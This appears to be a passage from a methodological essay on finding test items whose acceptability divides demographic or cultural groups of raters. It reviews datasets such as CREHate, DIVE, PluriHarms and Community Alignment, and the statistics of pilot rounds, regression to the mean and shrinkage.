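Some of the high-disagreement comments may also divide raters within each pool rather than between pools. Each pool gave only five ratings per comment, so the 95% margin of error on a single item's group gap can be around 60 percentage points. If a fifth of the comments truly divided every pool in half, chance alone would produce about ten on which one pool unanimously said "toxic" and the other unanimously said "not toxic". The comment about homosexuality was one of the 100 with the largest differences, so a tester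 would want to check that gap with new raters.

Goyal and colleagues also found that each pool rated some comments toxic more often than the other pool did. One comment sarcastically suggested that a man wasn't "brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. All five control raters judged it toxic, but none of the African American raters did, perhaps because they recognized a complaint about racism. These differences largely canceled out over the whole set, and the two pools did not differ significantly in how often they rated comments toxic.

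CREHate includes both posts collected with local keywords and posts from an existing, mostly American dataset. Lee and colleagues took the majority verdict of five raters in each country and found that pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the 980 mostly American posts and 76.2% of the 600 local ones. Disagreement was therefore about four percentage points higher on the local posts, a modest gain that may not come entirely from culture.

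Some of the disagreement on the local posts probably comes from how they were selected. Lee and colleagues had two raters from each post's own country screen the local posts, then kept equal numbers that neither, one or both raters called hate speech. The two raters had therefore disagreed on a third of the local posts, and such posts will probably split raters in any country. Lee and colleagues also suggest that comments on news videos, which appear only in the local set, brought in more political opinion and so more disagreement from personal bias.

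Panels of only five people also disagree by chance. When Lee and colleagues formed random panels from raters of all five countries, two panels agreed on about 81% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, so sorting raters by country added only about two percentage points of disagreement. Some pairs of countries differed much more than others. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7% of posts, but Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0%. Measuring how much the local posts contributed would require comparing country panels with random panels on those posts alone.

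Davani and colleagues drew half of D3CODE's comments at random, but only from comments *likely to evoke disagreement*, favoring those whose original toxicity scores were near the midpoint. That half is therefore not a random reference set for comparing kinds of content. With 40 comments per participant, each comment received about 38 ratings on average, or fewer than five for each of the eight regions. That is enough to study regional tendencies over many comments but not to identify which comments are contested.

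All of these comparisons used text that people had written, and an AI system may handle the same subjects differently. Some evidence suggests that the kind of content matters for AI outputs too. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters in the DIVE project disagreed more about images involving bias than about violent or sexual ones.

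Culturally specific items can also change which AI system comes out ahead. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) studied MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Reviewers labeled 28% of 2,850 questions culturally sensitive, meaning that a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, region or dialect. The questions have right answers, so they test knowledge and can't show disagreement between groups. But they do show that searching an existing pool for cultural content can turn up mainly questions about the culture that already dominates it. Of the tags that identified a culture, 86.5% were "Western", and most of those questions concerned the United States.

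Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all the reviewed questions and then on each part separately. An average of 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, compared with 3.4 on the neutral ones. Part of this difference comes from the design. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them will resemble the full ranking, while chance has a larger effect on rankings from the smaller sensitive set. Ranking the models on random subsets of 792 questions, the size of the sensitive set, would show how much change to expect from size alone.

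The humanities also account for 56% of the sensitive questions but only 10% of the neutral ones, while science and mathematics account for 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the neutral ones. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions overall, which Singh and colleagues attribute to this mix of subjects. In a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each kind, the models did worse on the sensitive ones. Testers who compare cultural items with neutral ones should therefore match them by subject and difficulty, because otherwise the difference in scores may have little to do with culture.

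### When keywords narrow the pool

Keyword searches find only posts that contain the expected words, so they miss sarcastic remarks that name nobody. Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the posts on which countries differed and found that sarcasm was the most common reason for disagreement. A pool built by searching for slurs also differs from the traffic an AI system normally receives, so a high rate of contested items in it is a poor guide to everyday use. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using fixed keywords and only two platforms may have biased their collection.

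Their screening addressed part of this problem. A keyword search alone would have returned an unknown mixture of abuse, news and harmless chatter, but the two local raters made it possible to keep the share of hateful posts between 40% and 48% in each country. Screening could not recover posts that the search had missed. Goyal and colleagues used classifiers instead of a word list to detect mentions of each group. They also included comments that mentioned neither group and, mainly to protect the raters, capped at 30% the share that an automatic toxicity detector scored as highly toxic.

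Another remedy is to use a keyword to find a local discussion and then sample other comments from it, including those without the keyword. Testers could then rate a random sample from the rest of the pool to check whether the keywords miss many contested items. For example, suppose 95% of the posts in the pool have no keywords and 2% of those are contested, while 30% of the posts with keywords are contested. The posts without keywords would still contain more contested items in total (1.9% of the whole pool against 1.5%).

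### When a translation creates the gap

If two groups read an item in different languages, they may disagree because the translation changed its meaning or tone. An English reply that calls a plan "crazy" sounds mild, but a translation that uses a clinical word for mental illness could offend people who would have accepted the original. The measured disagreement would then be partly due to the translation.

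Translation errors are common enough to take seriously. Singh and colleagues translated MMLU with Google Translate and had native speakers check samples in several languages. The checkers edited 36.9% of the questions they reviewed, though many of the edits may have improved only the fluency. Professional checkers edited more than twice the share that volunteers did, probably because they had more time. Models' scores also varied more between languages on culturally sensitive questions than on neutral ones. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how well the cultural references were translated.

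Even a faithful translation may not affect readers as the original does, and a test of offensiveness usually depends on that effect. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) scores translations of culturally specific terms from English into Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. For three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, functional equivalence scored lower than fidelity in eight of nine cases and the same in the ninth.

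The usual remedy for translation problems is to have native speakers check the items. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares models' cultural knowledge in local languages and English, and native speakers graded each translation as poor, acceptable or good. For most of the languages, few translations into English were graded poor. This check suits factual questions, where a translation succeeds if readers can still find the right answer. It isn't enough for judgments of tone, because two sentences can mean the same thing but differ in how rude they sound.

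Another option is to rewrite items for each culture. *The Art of Asking* (2025) compares models trained on prompts that were only translated with models trained on prompts that were also adapted to the local culture. Adaptation raised accuracy from 60.5% to 67.0% on Global MMLU's culturally sensitive questions and from 67.7% to 70.0% on the neutral ones. With 200 questions of each kind, these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that translation alone leaves out something that matters most for cultural content. However, adaptation makes it harder to measure a group gap, because groups that receive different versions no longer judge the same item.

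Testers can use bilingual raters to separate the effect of wording from the effect of group. Suppose that 60% of group A flags the original and 30% of group B flags the translation. The tester randomly assigns bilingual members of group A to read one version or the other. Of those who read the original, 60% flag it, compared with 40% of those who read the translation. Wording then accounts for 20 of the 30 points, which leaves a group gap of 10. The estimate depends on the bilingual raters being similar to the rest of their group, and they may not be.

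CREHate and D3CODE avoid translation by using only English, so everyone reads the same words, but this changes who takes part. D3CODE accepted only people who reported a high level of English, and in many countries such people are probably wealthier, better educated and more familiar with American culture than other people there. The regional differences it measured therefore apply to English speakers in each region, and the gaps between whole populations could be larger.

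## Generating prompts and answers that span a range of values

Test builders who can't find enough contested items can use a language model to write more. One method keeps the subject of a prompt fixed and rewrites the prompt in steps, for instance from a question about gun law to a request for help with smuggling guns. The other keeps the prompt fixed and offers raters several answers that express different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. Both methods give test builders more control than searching an archive does. But individual raters may disagree about these items without their ratings differing by group.

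### Varying the prompt

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a set of 150 prompts about harm, is a detailed example of the first method. The researchers started from 5,692 prompts in AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark based on risk categories from regulations and policies. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write 11 versions of each prompt, at levels from 0.0 (harmless) to 1.0 (plainly harmful), and got 62,612 candidates. In the series about guns, the prompt at 0.0 is a request for the legal steps to buy one, the prompt at 0.5 is a question about how "private sales" with no questions asked work, and the prompt at 1.0 is a request for a guide to smuggling.

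Two other models then described each candidate. One listed the harmful actions (in 16 categories) and harmful effects (in 7) that could follow from answering it. The other listed the values, rights and duties at stake, which Li and colleagues grouped into 39 categories, such as privacy or freedom of expression.

Li and colleagues chose the final 150 prompts with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate sets and keeps the best ones. Sets scored higher the closer their mix of levels and categories was to a target. The target put 64% of prompts at the middle levels (24% at 0.5 and 20% each at 0.4 and 0.6) and 1% each at levels 0.0 and 1.0. It also spread the prompts evenly over actions, effects and values, and no more than two could come from the same seed.

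One hundred people in the United States then rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They were told to imagine that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate response. This partly avoids the problem of bland answers to controversial prompts, although raters may have imagined different answers.

A prompt's intended level predicted its harm rating moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.59. The correlation would probably have been higher if the prompts had been spread evenly over the levels, because concentrating them in the middle leaves less variation to predict. Ratings varied more at levels 0.4 to 0.8 than at other levels. One prompt with widely varying ratings asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

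Some of that pattern follows from the scale. If the average rating of a prompt is 5 out of 100, most raters must have given it a low score, whereas an average of 50 is compatible with any amount of disagreement. The comparison with the extremes also rests on few prompts. If the algorithm met its targets, only about nine of the 150 prompts came from the four outermost levels.

### Borderline items and group-dividing items

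Li and colleagues wanted prompts on which people disagree, and they seem to have found them. But a tester looking for contested items needs more than that, because a borderline prompt may only be split. The instructions to DeepSeek-V3 show how easily this can happen. One way the model could raise a prompt's level was to make a larger share of the general population likely to see it as morally wrong. About half of people would object to a prompt in the middle of such a scale, but the instruction doesn't specify which people.

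There is still good reason to expect larger gaps on borderline prompts, because they magnify a general difference in strictness between groups. Suppose people object when a prompt's harm exceeds a personal threshold, thresholds in each of two groups follow a bell curve, and one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. On a prompt midway between the two averages, the groups' rates of objecting differ by 12 percentage points. On a prompt two standard deviations more harmful, they differ by less than 2 points, because almost everyone in both groups objects.

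Choosing borderline prompts, however, tends to miss objections that only a minority has, as ranking items by variance does. When half of all raters object, the objection rates of a 20% minority and the majority can differ by at most 62.5 percentage points, so a tester who keeps only such prompts will discard the sharpest conflicts between a small group and everyone else.

Li and colleagues could trace little of the variation in PluriHarms ratings to rater traits. They fitted regression models to the 15,000 ratings, using ten demographic characteristics and three psychological factors derived from questionnaires on values, morality, empathy and similar traits.

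| Information in the model | Share of variance in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Prompt features | 27.3% |
| Rater traits, prompt features and combinations of the two | 30–31% |

Li and colleagues reply, fairly, that the first figure is small by design because most of the variation arises between prompts. A set that runs from harmless questions to requests for criminal help will show large differences between prompts whoever the raters are, which leaves a smaller share of the variation for anything else to explain. The first model also gives each trait a single effect across all prompts, so gaps that run in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out.

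Contested items should therefore show up where rater traits interact with prompt features, and Li and colleagues found such interactions. White, straight and liberal raters each gave more weight to harm to children than other raters, and raters who considered religion important gave more weight to sexual content. Adding such interactions improved the model's fit even after a penalty for the extra complexity.

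The effects are small, however. The largest coefficient was 0.036, and the one for politics and harm to children was 0.032. If two raters are two standard deviations apart in politics and a prompt is two standard deviations above average on harm to children, the combination moves their ratings apart by 2 × 2 × 0.032, or about 0.13 standard deviations. That is about 4 points on the 100-point scale if the standard deviation of the ratings is 30 points. The first and third rows of the table also add up to almost 30%, so the combinations account for very little additional variance.

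Even the 2.3% may be partly due to chance. Li and colleagues had many ratings but only 100 raters, and their models of rater traits did not account for each person's tendency to rate high or low. Ten traits assigned to 100 people at random should explain about 10% of the differences between their average ratings. If those differences made up a fifth of the total variance, the random traits would explain about 2% of the total variance.

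There could still be large gaps on particular prompts, because the categories are broad and a gap on one prompt about religion could be averaged out by ten others. A tester can check this directly, since all 100 people rated every prompt. With 50 raters in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 30 points within groups, the difference between the groups' average ratings would have a margin of error of about 12 points. As with DICES, some differences would be due to chance, so a tester would have to confirm the largest ones with new raters.

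At least some of the disagreement in PluriHarms reflects fairly consistent differences between people, rather than carelessness, and their demographics capture these differences poorly. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to predict 50 of a person's ratings from 100 others. Its average error was 20 points when it was given the person's own ratings and 25 points when it was given the average ratings of all participants.

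### Varying the answers

Testers can use ordinary, unprovocative prompts if they vary the values expressed in the answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 prompts for everyday uses of a chatbot, such as drafting a wedding toast or choosing a present. They generated several answers to each prompt and selected three by hand, two expressing opposite poles of a value dimension and one that was balanced. The fourth answer was the default, which Llama 3.3 generated without any instruction about values.

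Most of the answer sets used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from *traditional* values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to *secular-rational* ones. The other runs from *survival* values, which stress economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and participation.

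The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and picked the best of the four answers to each. Zhang and colleagues scored a choice as 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression pole, 0.5 for the balanced answer and 0 for the opposite pole, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In every country, the averages clustered around the middle, but many people leaned clearly toward one pole.

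Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models gave secular-rational and self-expressive answers, a range that covered only 41% of the human participants' scores. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

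Some of the measured variety among people may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues left out choices of the default answer because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two options. But Americans chose the default 61% of the time, and each participant saw only about seven prompts per dimension, so a typical American's score rests on about three choices. Someone who picked among the other three answers at random would still average below 0.25 or above 0.75 in 30% of cases. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the variety is stable.

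The survey's answers also divided individuals without dividing the groups a tester might expect. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions account for much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, but they did not explain differences between the five countries here. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. For example, someone's belief in God may have little influence on which wedding toast they prefer. The countries did differ in how often people chose the default, from 35% in India to 61% in the United States, but the default's style or translation could explain that as well as its values could.

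### Why similar answers hide a gap

When raters choose between answers, their choices can reveal preferences only about the ways the answers differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. If one group wants a reply that affirms the user's faith and another wants a secular reply, a choice between two secular replies will not show this disagreement.

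In a standard model of choice, a group picks the first of two answers at a rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−wd)), where d is how much more religious the first answer is than the second and w is how much the group values religious content. Throughout the following example, w is 2 for group A and −2 for group B, so the groups have opposite preferences.

| Difference between the answers (d) | Group A picks the first | Group B picks the first | Group gap |
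|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The gap disappears when d is 0, no matter how strongly the groups feel. If the groups are the same size, raters as a whole split evenly between the two answers in all three rows, so overall disagreement is at its maximum. A tester who searches for items with high overall disagreement could therefore end up with pairs of answers that nobody can tell apart.

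Independent requests to a language model often produce answers that express similar values. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o four times to respond to a user who was procrastinating and wanted to chat, it agreed to chat each time and asked what was on the user's mind. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably add variety in values.

Their remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They implement it by asking a model, in a single request, to write four answers that represent diverse values. For the procrastinating user, GPT-4o wrote one reply that defended taking a break, one that offered to talk through the task and one that suggested working for just five minutes.

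Zhang and colleagues measured coverage, the share of four-answer sets in which at least one answer expressed a given value. Averaged over models, coverage of traditional values rose from 15% with independent requests to 60% with negatively correlated sampling, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%. With independent requests, a tester would need about 23 answers instead of four to reach 60% coverage of traditional values. This estimate assumes that each answer has the same chance of being traditional, which would be about 4% given the 15% coverage.

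Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could then learn a preference from raters' choices. They used GPT-4o as a simulated rater, had it pick the most traditional answer to each of several thousand PRISM prompts, and trained a small Llama model on its choices. If the trained model had learned the preference, it should have given more traditional answers than the original. With one training method, it did so in 49% of comparisons when the candidate answers came from independent requests to one model, 56% when they were PRISM's own answers from 21 models, and 81% when they were negatively correlated. Asking one model for variety therefore helped much more than using more models.

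The technique still fails fairly often. About 40% of the sets contained no traditional answer, and 47% contained no survival-oriented one. For the procrastinating user, the model Qwen2.5 produced four replies that all warmly agreed to chat. GPT-4o also labeled the values each answer expressed, and its labels matched the researchers' in only 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the dimension and language.

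Answers that differ in values may also differ in length, warmth or quality, and a group may prefer one for those reasons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have used other criteria. A tester could write a brief and a detailed version of each answer and check that the gap between groups appears in both. Widening the range of values can also make the answers less realistic. If a chatbot almost never gives a traditional answer unprompted, testers can learn what people want from a gap on such an answer, but little about the chatbot's usual output.

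Zhang and colleagues used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, which is more useful for studying disagreement than PRISM's single rater per prompt. But ten raters are still too few to measure the gap between groups on a single item. The researchers told the model that wrote the shared prompts to avoid politics, hate speech, health and human rights, so most of the disagreement has to come from differences between the answers.

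### OpenAI's collective alignment data

In *Collective alignment* (2025), a study of how its models should behave, OpenAI chose prompts for which the ideal behavior may be subjective and paired each with four varied answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about the same data. OpenAI based the synthetic prompts on principles in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It chose principles people could plausibly dispute, such as presenting any point on a spectrum of opinion, being empathetic, or declining to write erotica or gore. A model listed different views of the ideal answer and then wrote answers to match them, and the researchers drew four of these at random. The earlier account differs slightly, describing three answers that cover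 different realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o.

The main results compare participants with a model that ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time and disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Those subjects are reasonable places to look for items that divide groups, but the results don't identify any, because two groups could both reject the same rule, or could each agree with the ranking 80% of the time while objecting to different parts of it. OpenAI notes that participants also disagreed with one another, sometimes along cultural lines, and leaves those disagreements for future research.

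Participants' reasons show their disagreements more clearly. They rated possible criteria for a good answer and could write their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. But for a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the criteria with broad support included giving thorough arguments on both sides. As with controversy guidance, people can agree on how a chatbot should handle a divisive subject.

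After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, each with about 17 participants. If a prompt had eight raters in each of two groups, the margin of error for the gap between the groups would be up to about 50 points. A tester could use these data to shortlist prompts, but would need many more raters to confirm that any one of them is contested.

### Divisions the designers already know about

Each of these projects started from a list its designers had chosen. Li and colleagues used harms named in regulations and policies, Zhang and colleagues used dimensions from an established survey, and OpenAI used its own principles. Critics can therefore object that manufactured items only reveal divisions the designers put in.

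The objection is weaker than it sounds for the gaps that raters do show. Even when designers make one answer traditional and another secular, they can't decide which groups will prefer which. Zhang and colleagues used dimensions known to separate countries and found almost no separation, so their items tested a real hypothesis.

The objection is much stronger when a test finds no gap, because the test has no items to reveal a division that nobody thought of. For example, students in Ghana reported an objection to waving with the left hand, which would not appear in any of these sets unless a designer or a model happened to include it. Negatively correlated sampling helps a little, since the request for diverse values doesn't name any. The replies about procrastination, for instance, differed over rest and productivity, which neither survey dimension captures well. But the model then determines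 which values to include, and it may omit the same ones as the designers.

Asking participants what is missing is a more promising remedy. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each country, who could describe a better answer if none of the options suited them. For four further prompts, participants wrote the answers they would have preferred. Zhang and colleagues checked whether these answers fitted the four value dimensions they had in mind, and used the results to decide which two to concentrate on. They concede that they may still have missed some values, because each person saw only 14 prompts and the samples were small and unrepresentative.

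Participants' suggestions can help measure group gaps only if other people judge them. In OpenAI's study, only the participant who wrote a criterion rated it, so Hitzig and colleagues can show that someone cared about it but not whether one group cared more than another. A tester could turn the most common suggestions into new answers and show them to new raters from every group.

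## Finding contested items with a pilot round

Testers who write, collect or generate items are guessing which ones will divide groups. A *pilot round*, a small first collection of ratings, lets them check the guess before paying for a full set. Testers usually collect a few ratings of every item in the pool, score each item by how much its raters disagree, and then collect many more ratings of the highest-scoring items. The second set of ratings should come from *fresh raters*, people whose ratings weren't used to select the items.

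If the tester knows which groups the pilot raters belong to, the score can be the apparent group gap, which is the difference between the groups' rates in the pilot. Otherwise the score can only reflect overall disagreement, which favors items that split raters even if the groups don't differ.

### DIVE: images that safety raters disputed

DIVE is a set of 1,000 prompts, each with an AI-generated image. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) say they drew these pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, a contest for finding unsafe images. They say that collection has over 6,000 pairs, but the counts in their appendix add up to 5,219. Each pair already had six safety labels, which served as the pilot. One came from the participant who submitted the pair, and five came from policy raters, professionals trained in safety guidelines. The participant's label was always "unsafe",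 so every pair had between one and six "unsafe" labels.

Rastogi and colleagues sorted the pairs by type of harm and topic, such as bias about religion, and took 50 from each combination (100 from one broad category of violent images). Within each combination, they first took pairs with three "unsafe" labels, which meant an even split, then those with two, four, one, five and six, until they had enough. Pairs with two came before pairs with four because most policy raters had disagreed with the participant on them, and pairs with one came before pairs with five for the same reason.

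| "Unsafe" labels | Policy raters who said "unsafe" | Pairs in the original collection | Pairs in DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 1,768 | 366 |
| 2 | 1 of 5 | 447 | 228 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 219 | 165 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 196 | 134 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 281 | 52 |
| 6 | 5 of 5 | 2,308 | 55 |

Pairs with two, three or four "unsafe" labels made up 17% of the original collection and 53% of DIVE. When these pairs ran out in some combinations, Rastogi and colleagues filled the remaining places with less disputed ones. More than a third of DIVE consists of pairs that only the participant called unsafe.

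The rule selects for disagreement among policy raters and between them and the participant, not for disagreement between groups. In the opening section's example, half of each group flags item X, while item Z is flagged by 5% of the majority and 60% of a minority that makes up 20% of the population. If the five policy raters were drawn at random from this population, X would receive two to four "unsafe" labels 78% of the time and Z 58% of the time. If all five belonged to the majority, Z would receive that many only 23% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues say they had no demographic information about the policy raters, so nobody can tell how often the rule missed items like Z.

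The pairs that only the participant called unsafe may partly make up for this by including stereotypes that the policy raters missed. However, the contest also gave participants a reason to call too many pairs unsafe.

For the second round, Rastogi and colleagues recruited raters in the United States and Britain from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. After they removed unreliable raters, 637 people remained. Each had judged about 50 pairs, giving 31,980 responses, or about 32 per pair. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, but this doesn't show how much disagreement the selection added, because the same people did not rate a random sample of the original collection.

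Rastogi and colleagues then looked for pairs that one group would flag and everyone else would pass. For each pair, they drew five responses from the group and five from all other raters, and checked whether the average harm score was above a threshold in one set and below it in the other. They repeated this 100 times and kept the pairs that met this condition at least half the time. Of the 450 "bias" pairs, Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that other raters passed.

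Even this yield is uncertain, because 32 responses per pair leave only about six for each ethnic group. A program that draws five of those six responses gets nearly the same people every time, so repeating the draw doesn't guard against those six being unusual members of their group. If the answers were yes or no, the margin of error for the gap between six raters and the other 26 would be up to about 44 percentage points. A permutation test, like the one used with the group association index, would show how many pairs to expect from chance alone.

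### Using the pilot to choose raters

A pilot can also help a tester decide who should rate the remaining items. Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*, simulated this with existing ratings from DICES-350, whose conversations are labeled for 25 types of harm. They drew 50 conversations as a pilot and used the ratings from all of the roughly 120 raters. For each type of harm, they found the demographic group that answered "unsafe" most often. They then assigned five raters to each of the other 300 conversations, at least three of them from the group most sensitive to that conversation's type of harm. For comparison, they also assigned five random raters to each conversation.

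A conversation counted as flagged if at least one of its five raters called it unsafe. Across 1,000 runs, choosing raters this way raised recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the raters flagged, from 79.5% to 83.0%. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that really counted as unsafe, barely changed, from 96.5% to 96.3%. The procedure needs about 7,500 ratings, compared with 42,000 for the full dataset.

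These figures depend heavily on what counts as unsafe. Parrish and colleagues used a threshold of 10% of all raters, which 92% of conversations met. Someone who flagged every conversation would therefore have a recall of 100% and a precision of 92%. They also tried a threshold of 15%, which 80% of conversations met, and recall again rose by about three points.

The gain is also small compared with what one more rater would add. At least 10% of all raters flagged each unsafe conversation, so a sixth random rater would have caught at least a tenth of those that five random raters missed, which would raise recall by two points or more. Some of the gain may also come from strictness, since raters from a group that flags everything more often will catch more unsafe conversations whether or not they understand that type of harm better.

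Testers who want contested items could adapt the method by measuring the gap between groups for each harm type in the pilot, then drawing more items from the types with large gaps. They would need a pilot of more than 50 conversations. Fourteen of the 25 harm types each appear in 3% or less of DICES-350 conversations, so a pilot of 50 contains at most one or two examples of each.

### How often a small pilot picks the wrong items

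When only a few people from each group rate an item, large apparent gaps are common even if the groups have identical views. If half of each group would flag an item and five people from each group rate it, the true gap is zero, but the apparent gap will average 25 percentage points. About 10.9% of such items will show a gap of 60 points or more, such as when four people in one group flag the item and only one in the other does.

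Suppose the pool has 10,000 items, of which 500 are contested, with true rates of 20% in one group and 80% in the other. On the remaining 9,500, both groups have a true rate of 50%. A tester who keeps every item with an apparent gap of at least 60 points will select about 339 contested items and 1,039 uncontested ones. This is much better than random selection, which would yield only about 69 contested items out of 1,378. But three-quarters of the selected items have no true gap between the groups, and the tester misses about 161 contested items.

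The tester can raise the cut-off or collect more ratings:

| Pilot raters per group | Lowest gap kept | Pilot ratings | Contested items kept | Uncontested items kept | Share contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 points | 100,000 | 339 | 1,039 | 25% |
| 5 | 80 points | 100,000 | 188 | 204 | 48% |
| 10 | 60 points | 200,000 | 315 | 112 | 74% |

Raising the cut-off removes most of the uncontested items, but it also loses nearly half of the contested ones that the lower cut-off kept. Doubling the number of raters removes even more uncontested items and loses few contested ones, but it costs twice as much.

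The example is a worst case, because ratings vary most when the true rate is 50%. If both groups would flag an item 10% of the time, the chance of an apparent gap of 60 points or more is only about 1%. A pool of 9,500 such items would produce about 100 false selections instead of 1,039. The items a pilot wrongly selects therefore tend to be split ones, so scoring items by their apparent gap does not fully prevent confusing split items with contested ones.

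### Regression to the mean

Items with extreme scores in a pilot usually have less extreme scores when new people rate them, an effect called *regression to the mean*. An item can score high because the true gap between groups is large, because chance inflated the measured gap, or both. Selecting high scorers therefore favors items whose gaps were inflated by chance, and that inflation doesn't carry over to new ratings.

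In the example with five raters per group, the 1,378 selected items have an average apparent gap of 67 points but an average true gap of 15. Even the contested items among them look more divisive than they are, with an average apparent gap of 74 points and a true gap of 60.

The effect has misled researchers. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examines ImageNet-v2, an image recognition test set whose builders tried to match the older ImageNet. The builders asked about ten annotators per image whether the image matched its label, and used the share who said yes to choose comparable images. They measured an average share of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for the new set.

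Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new annotators per image and got 85% for ImageNet and 81% for ImageNet-v2. They had screened their annotators more carefully, which may explain why both figures rose, but the order of the two sets also reversed, with ImageNet now higher. The candidates for ImageNet-v2 came from a pool of photographs that people generally found harder to match to their labels, so many of those with high scores had got them by chance. Image classifiers had scored 11.7 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet, and Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 points of this drop remain after correcting for this error.

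They compare the problem to flipping coins. About one fair coin in a thousand lands heads ten times in a row, and its flips look exactly like those of a two-headed coin. New flips can separate the two kinds of coin, which no analysis of the original ten can do.

### Confirming the gaps with fresh raters

To check whether the pilot disagreements arose by chance, testers can show the selected items to new raters from the same groups. Asking the pilot raters again is not enough, because if the five people from one group happened to be unusually strict, or misread an item, they will probably give much the same answers.

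The tester should then estimate each gap from the new ratings alone. Suppose a tester instead combines the five pilot raters per group with 25 new ones. The uncontested items that the pilot selected had an average apparent gap of 64 points in the pilot and will have an average gap of zero in the new ratings. Averaging over all 30 raters per group would still give these items an apparent gap of 11 points.

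The tester should also keep the direction of the gap fixed. If group B flagged an item more often in the pilot, the tester should subtract group A's new rate from group B's, even if the result is negative. Always subtracting the smaller rate from the larger would make every gap positive, so items with no gap would again appear to have one.

In the running example, having 25 fresh raters per group rate the 1,378 items would take about 68,900 ratings. If the tester keeps the items with a new gap of at least 30 points in the same direction as before, about 337 contested and 17 uncontested items will remain. The two rounds together take about 169,000 ratings, compared with 500,000 for having 25 people per group rate the whole pool. The second round does not recover the 161 contested items that the pilot missed.

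DIVE used new raters for its second round, so chance in the policy raters' labels doesn't inflate the differences it measured between groups. But DIVE then selected 24 to 28 "bias" pairs per group using its own ratings, so confirming those pairs would require another round with new raters.

### Shrinking the pilot's estimates

A tester who can't afford a second round can at least correct for the expected exaggeration. *Shrinkage* means moving each apparent gap towards the average for the whole pool, by a larger amount when it rests on fewer ratings. The reasoning is the same as for the coins. Whether a surprising result is real depends partly on how common such items are in the pool. In the running example, this can be calculated exactly:

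| Apparent gap in the pilot | Contested items | Uncontested items | Chance that the item is contested | Expected true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 151 | 835 | 15% | 9 points |
| 80 points | 134 | 186 | 42% | 25 points |
| 100 points | 54 | 19 | 74% | 45 points |

A real tester doesn't know how many items are contested and has to estimate how much true gaps vary. A common rule, for a pool in which the average gap is zero, is

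shrunken gap = apparent gap × V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance of the true gaps across the pool, and E is the variance that chance adds to each apparent gap. The tester can calculate E from the number of ratings and estimate V by subtracting E from the variance of the apparent gaps.

If the contested items in the example are equally likely to go in either direction, V is 0.018 and E is about 0.098, so the rule multiplies every gap by 0.15. It shrinks an apparent gap of 100 points to 15, but the exact answer is 45. The rule shrinks the gap too much because it works best when true gaps follow a bell curve, but in this pool most are zero and a few are large.

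Shrinkage by this rule can change the order of the items, and so which ones the tester selects, only when they have different numbers of ratings. With the same V, a gap of 100 points based on three raters per group shrinks to about 10 points, while a gap of 40 points based on 20 raters per group shrinks to about 17, so the item with the smaller apparent gap is the better candidate.

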